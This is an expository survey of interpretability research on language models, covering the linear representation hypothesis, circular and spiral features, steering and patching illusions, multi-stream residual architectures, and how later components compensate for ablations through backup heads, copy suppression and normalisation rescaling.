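The linear representation hypothesis says that a feature can have its own direction, even if that direction doesn't correspond to any word. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but found that researchers rarely agree on what would refute the hypothesis. The strong form covers every feature a network uses, so one counterexample would refute it. The weak form covers only some features, which makes it easy to support and nearly impossible to refute.

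Calling features linear is also ambiguous, because it can describe how they are written into an activation or how they are read from it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a dot product can recover each weight.

Suppose a model writes a "cat" feature along (1, 0) and a "happy" feature along (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 produces (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the "cat" direction gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" points partly the same way. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to "happy", gives the correct strength, 2. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the one the model writes it along, so a steering vector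 and a probe for the same feature can differ and both be correct.

Reading features linearly also takes more room. Let *m* be the number of features, *k* the number active at once and *d* the number of dimensions. If any decoding procedure is allowed, a *d* proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. With dot products alone, Garg and colleagues prove that $k^2\log m$ is enough, and that one can't do much better, because *d* must be at least proportional to

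$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$$

Doubling the number of features active at once therefore roughly doubles the space needed in one case and almost quadruples it in the other. The total number of features matters far less because it appears only inside a logarithm. A model can store a huge number of linearly readable features, but it can't have many of them active together. These results limit what is possible, but they don't show that language models stay within those limits.

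Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, take the distinction further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. Their example is a well-known study of refusal in chat models. Researchers added a vector to the activations, an intervention affected by the vector's length, and also removed all activity along the same vector, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and the study reports them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute the experiments, but they argue that the two interventions treat the vector as different mathematical objects, so success with one doesn't automatically support the other.

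### The evidence for directions

The strongest evidence comes from features that researchers can both read and change. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists evidence that many other features are represented linearly, including sentiment in GPT-2 small and Pythia, the latitude and longitude of places in Llama 2, and truthfulness in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

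A linear probe may fail only because the researcher has chosen the wrong feature. In one early case, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. Linear probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy.

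In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, however, researchers found linear representations only for relations whose two sides often occur together in text, such as country and capital, and not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to the last layer, where the unembedding matrix acts directly on the stream. These arguments don't establish linearity in the intermediate layers, where most circuit analysis takes place.

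### Features that need more than one direction

Days of the week are the standard counterexample. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, as they do the months of the year. An idealised version places day *n* at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/7),\ \sin(2\pi n/7)\big)$$

with Monday as day 0. Along the first axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both have −0.90. A single direction can't tell all seven apart and also keep each day next to its neighbours.

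Steering fails for a related reason. Moving two days ahead means rotating by two sevenths of a circle, so the vector to add depends on the starting day. From Monday to Wednesday it is (−1.22, 0.97), and from Thursday to Saturday it is (0.68, −1.41). Averaging these differences over all seven days, a common way to build a steering vector, gives exactly the zero vector, even though the model represents the days in an orderly way.

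Studies from 2025 found other curved shapes in larger models. Lee and colleagues' survey lists spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

The circle refutes the idea that every feature is a single direction. Yao and colleagues still regard it as compatible with a linear hypothesis that allows features with more than one dimension, because it lies in a flat plane and a linear map can pick out a plane as easily as a line. Some small recurrent networks, an older design, provide a stronger counterexample because they store a token's position in nested shells. The survey lists no comparable example for a transformer language model, where the clearest exceptions are circles and spirals.

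Most behaviours that people want to steer have no known shape. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis unrelated to the work on parameter decomposition, tested steering vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, but these worked about equally well.

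The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The circle of days shows how this could happen. But the correlations would look much the same if some datasets mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction.

### What happens when any map is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is risky to look for curved features with more flexible tools. The paper studies a popular test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The test swaps the value of one of the algorithm's variables between two runs of the network.

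The algorithm proposed for the IOI task has a single internal variable, which records whether the names in a prompt come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The test has four steps.

1. Train a reversible map that turns the activations at one layer into new coordinates, some of which are assigned to the variable.
2. Run the network on two prompts and replace those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second.
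3. Map the result back into ordinary activations and let the network finish.
4. Count how often the output is the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers normally restrict the map to a rotation or reflection of the activation space. When Sutter and colleagues also tried small reversible neural networks, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models of 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters with entirely random weights. A network with random weights can't do the task, so it can't be carrying out the algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability and was close to perfect only at the end.

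Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. As long as different inputs produce different activations, the activations contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then do the algorithm's computation itself, by computing the variable from the activations and producing new activations that lead the network to the desired answer.

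The linear restriction therefore allows the test to fail. But a researcher who insists on it will miss non-linear features, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how much flexibility to permit. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they too had learned some of it.

Testing on new inputs offers some protection, because the flexible maps did badly on prompts with names that had not occurred in training. The theorem only guarantees that a perfect map exists for given inputs, not that anyone could learn one that works on others. Circular features don't force the dilemma, because a linear map can assign two coordinates to one variable.

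### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

Linear maps can mislead more subtly when patching a small subspace changes the output as predicted, but through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this "interpretability illusion" in 2024.

Suppose a network has an input *x* of +1 or −1, three hidden values $h=(x,0,x)$, and the output $2h_2+h_3$. The output always equals *x*, and the information travels only through $h_3$, because $h_2$ is always zero and the output doesn't depend on $h_1$. Suppose we then take the run with *x* = 1 and replace only the component of *h* along (1, 1, 0) with its value from the run with *x* = −1. This changes *h* from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes −1.

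The patch flips the answer completely by taking the difference between the runs from $h_1$, which has no effect on the answer, and using it to activate $h_2$, which is otherwise inactive. As a result, (1, 1, 0) can be mistaken for the direction that stores *x*. Patching all three values would also flip the answer, but through $h_3$. Any method that searches for the direction with the biggest effect can find a misleading combination like (1, 1, 0). Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed some of these criticisms.

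*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds a related problem in transformers and traces it to attention. Copying a whole activation from one run to another keeps 90% of its effect when the attention weights are frozen. Patches along learned directions can have effects that whole-activation patching doesn't produce, and these come largely from changes in the attention weights at the position where the model gives its answer. To turn a small attention weight $\alpha$ into a large one, an intervention has to raise the attention score by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 1%. A direction trained to have a large effect can raise the score that much in cases where a swap between two natural activations doesn't. Comparing the two kinds of patch, with and without frozen attention, is therefore a useful check on a direction found by optimisation.

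### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Keeping only a model's most important directions has a similar weakness, because which directions seem important depends on the inputs used to choose them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, using examples up to ten levels deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head by projecting its queries and keys onto their leading directions, then compared the simplified model with the original.

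On new examples with familiar bracket patterns, four directions were enough for the simplified model to agree with the original almost every time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone judging the original by the simplified model would have underestimated it. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters had the same effect.

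A different simplification erred in the other direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, which requires no data to set up. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better. From the simplified model, an analyst would have concluded that the original had learned a cleaner rule than it had.

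Friedman and colleagues found the same gaps in larger models that predict code one character at a time, which they trained on Java and tested on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models were less faithful in the new settings, especially for predictions that depend on one precise feature, such as which bracket to close. Losing a few directions matters less when many local cues point to the same character. The lookup table that a cross-layer transcoder learned for the XOR network is an extreme case of the same failure.

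### Models without a single running sum

All of this takes for granted that the stream is one sum. In a standard transformer, the sum grows as layers add to it, so each layer's share of the total shrinks with depth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives this dilution as the reason why the Kimi team proposed attention residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer *l* as the weighted sum

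$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer *i*, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for layer *l*. To save memory, models can group layers into blocks and attend to the total of each block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that does this, with four transformer layers per block.

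With the weights $\alpha$ frozen, the input to any layer is still an exact sum that can be split into contributions. But the weights depend on the token and on the outputs themselves, so freezing them would hide why a layer drew on one earlier output and not another, just as freezing attention patterns hides why a head attended to a word. It is also less clear what to apply a logit lens to, because every layer has its own mixture and no common total passes from one layer to the next. A later layer can also reduce an earlier output's contribution by giving it a low weight, without writing −3 to cancel it. Tests of interpretability methods on such models are hard to find.

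Researchers have done more with hyper-connections. In the version that DeepSeek uses, the rows and columns of each matrix that mixes the parallel streams sum to one. Mixing therefore moves information between the streams without changing their total:

$$\mathbf{1}^\top x_{\ell+1}=\mathbf{1}^\top x_\ell+\Big(\sum_j H_{\text{post},j}\Big)F_\ell$$

This total behaves like an ordinary residual stream, except that each layer's output is scaled by a coefficient that varies from token to token. Direct logit attribution would still work for a model whose output depended only on the total. Intermediate layers are harder to analyse because each reads its own weighted mixture of the streams.

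In small models, the extra streams may not matter much. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained crosscoders on models with four streams and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to the same stream, and the layers also read mostly from that stream and wrote mostly to it. Its activations were much larger than those of the other streams, which alone could make its decoder vectors longer. Still, the measures agree, which suggests that these models work more or less like a transformer with one stream.

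*Ablate and Rescue* tested the causal roles of streams in a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. The experimenters set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions was undone. Restoring stream 0 undid an average of 71% to 84% of the change, depending on which other stream was missing, while restoring stream 1 undid only 58% to 67%. Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar activations but weren't equally useful, so comparing activations alone would have missed the difference. For the same reason, *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) combined ablations with a logit lens applied separately to each stream in a fine-tuned model.

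*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model in practical use with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention layer or MLP reads from and writes to about two of the streams, a concentrated pattern like that in the smaller models, but the dominant stream changes with depth. Streams 0 and 1 supply most of the input in the first half of the layers, and streams 2 and 3 in the second. The streams hold different information, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. Analysing only one stream might be enough in the small models, but here it would miss much of the computation.

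Zhao and colleagues then changed the mixing matrices and measured perplexity, a standard score for prediction error, on web text.

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41% |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 0.2% |

Mixing in the first half of the model is essential, but it hardly needs to vary from token to token. An analyst could therefore treat the early matrices as constants and drop the late ones with little effect on the model's predictions. Contributions from different layers would then add up again after multiplication by known matrices. The read and write weights would still vary, and the average error on ordinary text can be small even when errors on particular prompts are large, as happened with the GPT-2 XL model without LayerNorm.

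## How later components offset an ablation

Even when components' contributions add up exactly, removing one component can change what later ones write. In self-repair, some later components add more to the answer or subtract less from it, which makes up for part of the loss. This violates the assumption that components act independently, and an ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant.

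### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads in their circuit for the indirect object task. They had already identified three, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and path patching had shown that each has a large direct effect. When they replaced the outputs of all three at once with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 from the original 3.56.

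They then repeated the path patching with the name movers disabled, to see which heads now produced the answer. They picked eight that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Four of these attend to the right name and copy it, as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. The last two mostly copy the repeated name, which works against the right answer, so not all eight back up the name movers.

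Heads 9.0 and 9.7, two of the eight, can't have reacted to the ablation. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers, and heads in one layer work in parallel. The third name mover is one layer later. The two heads are on the list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown.

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also changed after the ablation. Head 11.10 pushed less strongly against the right name, and 10.7 now pushed slightly towards it.

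### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they ablated one whole attention layer or MLP at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output from each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the ablation's total effect on that logit.

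For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, and the two measures were only weakly related except in late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution to the answer and may also remove input that later layers depend on.

To find the reason, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In their example prompts, one later attention layer, layer 20, contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. Several late MLPs had been lowering the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

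"The Hydra Effect" describes layers as loosely coupled because ablating one affected only a few later ones. This conclusion is about the layers' contributions to the output. A later layer might still use features that the ablated layer normally provides, or another layer might replace those features too. The experiment can't distinguish these cases.

To measure the compensation across the whole dataset, they added up the changes in the direct effects (DE) of all later layers:

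$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\ell\,\in\,\text{later layers}}\big(\mathrm{DE}_\ell^{\text{ablated}}-\mathrm{DE}_\ell^{\text{intact}}\big)$$

At middle layers, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It correlated most strongly with the lost direct effect at layer 23 of 32 (R² = 0.92). Attention supplied most of the compensation for ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 MLPs supplied nearly all of it.

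Erasure and true backup can produce the same ablation result. Suppose a component adds *x* to a logit and a later component adds *f*. In erasure, *f* is always −*x*, so the sum is zero whether or not the first component works. In true backup, *f* is zero while the first component works and equals the usual value of *x* when it fails, so the sum stays at that value. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, although its contribution normally reaches the output only in true backup.

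### Single heads on ordinary text

Narrow sets of prompts might exaggerate self-repair, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. Their main experiments used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models learned. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

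$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, measured relative to the average logit, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement adds nothing, so its direct effect changes by −0.5.

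| Change in the correct logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensates |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later components restore 60% of the loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The model does better without the head |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components work worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda don't count the last case as self-repair and call it downstream breakage.

They found self-repair in several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama 7B, mainly in later layers. To test each head's main role, they compared models using only the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually partial, and ablating a repaired head still did a little damage on average.

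Self-repair also varied enormously from token to token. In Pythia-410M, for instance, head 20.14 has a substantial direct effect on some tokens, but Rushing and Nanda found that this did not correlate with the effect of ablating the head. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation when they ablated whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had hoped that single heads would be more predictable. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear explanation.

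Networks that process tables and images also compensate for ablations. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that in models that make predictions from tables, later layers made up for a skipped layer in the middle or towards the end, but not for one near the start. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with equally large disturbances unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The compensation depended on what the block computed and not on the size of the disturbance, so it isn't just a general tolerance for noise.

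### Heads that subtract less and heads that take over

The negative name movers turned out to have a more general function. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because words that have already occurred often recur. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction through its query, attends to the earlier "love", and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

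Much of this is visible in the weights. When McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, the head matched it most strongly with the same token for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head suppresses the right answer in the indirect object task because that answer is a copied word.

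Copy suppression leads to self-repair because it depends on the prediction that it suppresses. Without the name movers, the model no longer strongly predicts "Mary" by the time it reaches head 10.7, so the head attends less to "Mary" and subtracts less. A head whose contribution goes from −2 to −0.5 restores 1.5 logits without ever supporting the right answer. With $x_c$ for a later head's contribution before the ablation and $y_c$ for its contribution afterwards, McDougall and colleagues define its share of the repair as

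$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%.

Backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to the names because of the name movers' output, so they attend more and copy more when the name movers are ablated. It isn't clear what signal they respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested one candidate, the direction that represents the name in the output. Most backup heads behaved much the same when this direction was removed from the change in their queries, and even the negative heads depended on it only in part.

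In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the output of Pythia-410M's main name-copying heads only from the input of selected later heads, while all other components still received it. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backup heads hardly did, although they had compensated after a full ablation. The backup heads in this model may therefore respond to changes in some component between the name-copying heads and themselves.

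Gupta and colleagues also worked out how to account for all of the repair. The direct contribution that an ablation removes equals the drop in the output plus three kinds of repair:

$$D = H + R + B + N$$

The ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) were disabled to measure how much of the logit difference between the two names each kind of later component restored. *D* is the lost contribution, and *H* is the remaining harm. *R* is the reduction in copy suppression, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation.

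| Source of repair | Logits restored |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads subtract less | 0.32 |
| Other heads and MLPs | 0.51 |
| Final normalisation | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

The copy-suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 before the ablation, so weakening their suppression could raise it only slightly. When Gupta and colleagues disabled twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads.

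Self-repair can also occur when a component is damaged but not removed. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten name-copying heads at very low precision. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues traced part of the Hydra effect to MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If ablating the head also brings the neuron's contribution to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. The neuron's contribution disappears because the output it normally cancels is gone, as with the clearing heads that Janiak and colleagues found.

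Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons in the last MLP of Pythia-160M. They ablated head 10.11, which comes just before it, and selected the tokens on which the MLP compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the erasure.

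A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. After Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But picking the strongest neuron after the fact will always favour large values. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out. The neurons that compensate most vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

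Erasure also happens when nothing has been ablated. In *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer partly cancels the previous layer's output, and cancels more when that output is larger. Models learn this behaviour during training. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

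### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Self-repair can occur even if no later head or neuron changes at all, because the final normalisation divides by a number proportional to the vector's length, or norm. Suppose the vector has norm 10 and the experimenter removes a part of norm 6 that is at right angles to the rest. What remains has norm

$$\sqrt{10^2-6^2}=8$$

The model now divides by 8 instead of 10, so every remaining contribution grows by a quarter.

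Say the correct token's logit was 5, of which the removed part contributed 1. The other components contributed 4, which the rescaling raises to 5. The ablation then has no effect on this logit, although the removed part supplied a fifth of it. In general, if *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor afterwards, and no later component changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

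which here gives 0.25 × 5 − 1.25 × 1 = 0.

The change in norm depends on the direction of the removed part. If it had pointed the same way as the rest, the norm would have dropped to 4 and the remaining contributions would have grown by a factor of 2.5. In the opposite direction, removing it would have raised the norm to 16 and shrunk the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablations usually shorten the vector because components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions. A single head changes the norm far less than in this example, but small changes can still matter. If contributions grow by 2%, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens widens by 0.2.

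In Pythia models, each attention layer runs in parallel with its MLP, so only the final normalisation can compensate for ablating a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where it had mattered most. The normalisation's divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zero sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been adding to it.

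Across models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this number as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement. The restored fraction can take extreme values on single tokens, so they capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that the same average could arise if normalisation restored more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and little on the others.

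Other studies found that normalisation played a smaller role, partly because they measured something different. Gupta and colleagues found that it supplied 0.14 of the 0.97 logits restored in GPT-2 XL. They measured the difference between the logits of two names, whereas Rushing and Nanda compared the correct token's logit with the average over the whole vocabulary. The second difference is usually much larger, so the same rescaling changes it by more. Ahmad and colleagues put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5% for the neurons they checked in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced a signal for "true" with one for "false" instead of deleting it. Replacement doesn't necessarily shorten the vector, and they warn that their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

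### Drawing conclusions from ablations

A component can do a lot in the intact model even if ablating it has little effect. Someone who only knocked out the three name movers together would conclude that they account for about 5% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues found these heads only because path patching held the other heads at their original outputs, which kept them from compensating.

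Later components may routinely erase part of a component's direct effect, so the direct effect isn't automatically the better measure. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a component has a single "true effect" when later components fully compensate for its ablation. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that normally produces an answer is responsible for it, or the components that would compensate if that layer were ablated. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The direct effect is useful for describing how the intact model assembles its output, and the total effect for predicting what happens if someone deletes the component.

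The problem is milder for circuit discovery, because the researcher only has to decide which components belong in the circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides much of their effect. This fails if the repair is almost complete, as it can be on a narrow task. And if self-repair offsets some components more than others, borderline ones may be wrongly included or excluded.

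Compensation also makes automated searches harder. McGrath and colleagues came across the Hydra effect while working on an algorithm that ablates components one after another. Each ablation changes what the remaining components do, so later measurements come from an already altered network. Ablating a backup head may also show no effect until the heads it backs up have been ablated. The search method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) is based on this idea.

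Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. These precautions keep the model closer to its normal operation, but any ablation can still produce a combination of activations that no real input would. Some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of such combinations.

### Why models might repair themselves

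Nobody ablates components while a model is in use, so it is puzzling that models withstand it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so trains the model not to rely on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect, so dropout isn't necessary, though it might strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the Pythia models differ from GPT-2 in other ways too, such as having separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the comparison doesn't show that dropout is the cause.

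McGrath and colleagues suggest that training involves a "natural dropout", in which updates occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can compensate for the loss. They call this conjecture and don't test it.

Self-repair could also be a by-product of something useful for other reasons. Copy suppression improves GPT-2 small's predictions on ordinary text, perhaps by correcting earlier heads that copy too readily or by preventing overconfidence. Either benefit would be enough to explain why training produces it, even if no component ever failed. Rescaling needs even less explanation, because it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation.

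Backup heads are harder to explain this way, and Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis for them. On this view, many components each move the current prediction a little closer to the right one, and several can do the same job. If one head copies the name, its output signals to later heads that the copying is done. If an experimenter disables that head, the cue for copying remains in the residual stream, and a later head copies the name instead.

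Some evidence supports this. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, so they do more than replace ablated name movers. They begin copying in the indirect object task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. Adding three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input reduced its direct effect. Other heads contributed more after the same kind of intervention.

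The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that previous token heads and induction heads don't get repaired, perhaps because they are needed on almost every text and the model has dedicated heads for the job. Their formula could hardly detect repair of previous token heads, though, because these heads work mainly by passing information to other heads and so have little direct effect for later components to restore.

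## Whether repair is triggered by damage, and how it changes with model size

If a later component contributes more to the answer after an ablation, it may have been dormant until the damage activated it, or it may have been opposing the removed signal all along and now has less to oppose. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup name movers in GPT-2 small as dormant, although they already added 0.57 logits to the right name before the ablation, compared with 1.68 after it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it only compares the intact model with one damaged state.

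### Ablation as a dose

In "Every Ablation Is a Dose", Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured a model's verdict by its margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, whose effect on the verdict was large. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57%.

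They then turned the core's signal down by degrees. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a(x)-a(x')}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At +1 the neuron keeps its normal activation. At 0 it sits halfway between the two statements and carries no information about which of them the model is reading. At −1 its signal is fully inverted.

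Ordinary ablations also apply doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, well past full inversion, while setting it to a dataset average of 2 is a dose of 0. For another pair, with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same average is a dose of −5. Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen statement leaves the signal alone about half the time and inverts it the other half. Rushing and Nanda used activations from unrelated text and found that self-repair varied enormously from token to token. Uncontrolled doses could explain part of that variation.

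### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues next looked at components after the core, mostly single neurons but also single directions that a head or MLP writes. They measured each one's contribution *E* as the margin lost when it takes the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the same strength for both statements. Between doses of +1 and −1, this contribution roughly follows a straight line:

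$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what component *r* contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution changes with the core's signal. As the signal weakens, a component with a negative slope (a counterweight) contributes more, while one with a positive slope (a relay) contributes less because it passes the signal on.

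One neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B has a constant of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It therefore lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and by almost nothing when the core is inverted. Comparing only the intact model with the neutral dose would give 0.40 of self-repair, even though the neuron still pushes the model away from the right verdict at that dose.

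The shape of the response matters because very different components can look the same under ablation. The contributions below are invented.

| Later component | Dose +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup that switches on at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight, constant 0, slope −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Counterweight, constant 1, slope −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

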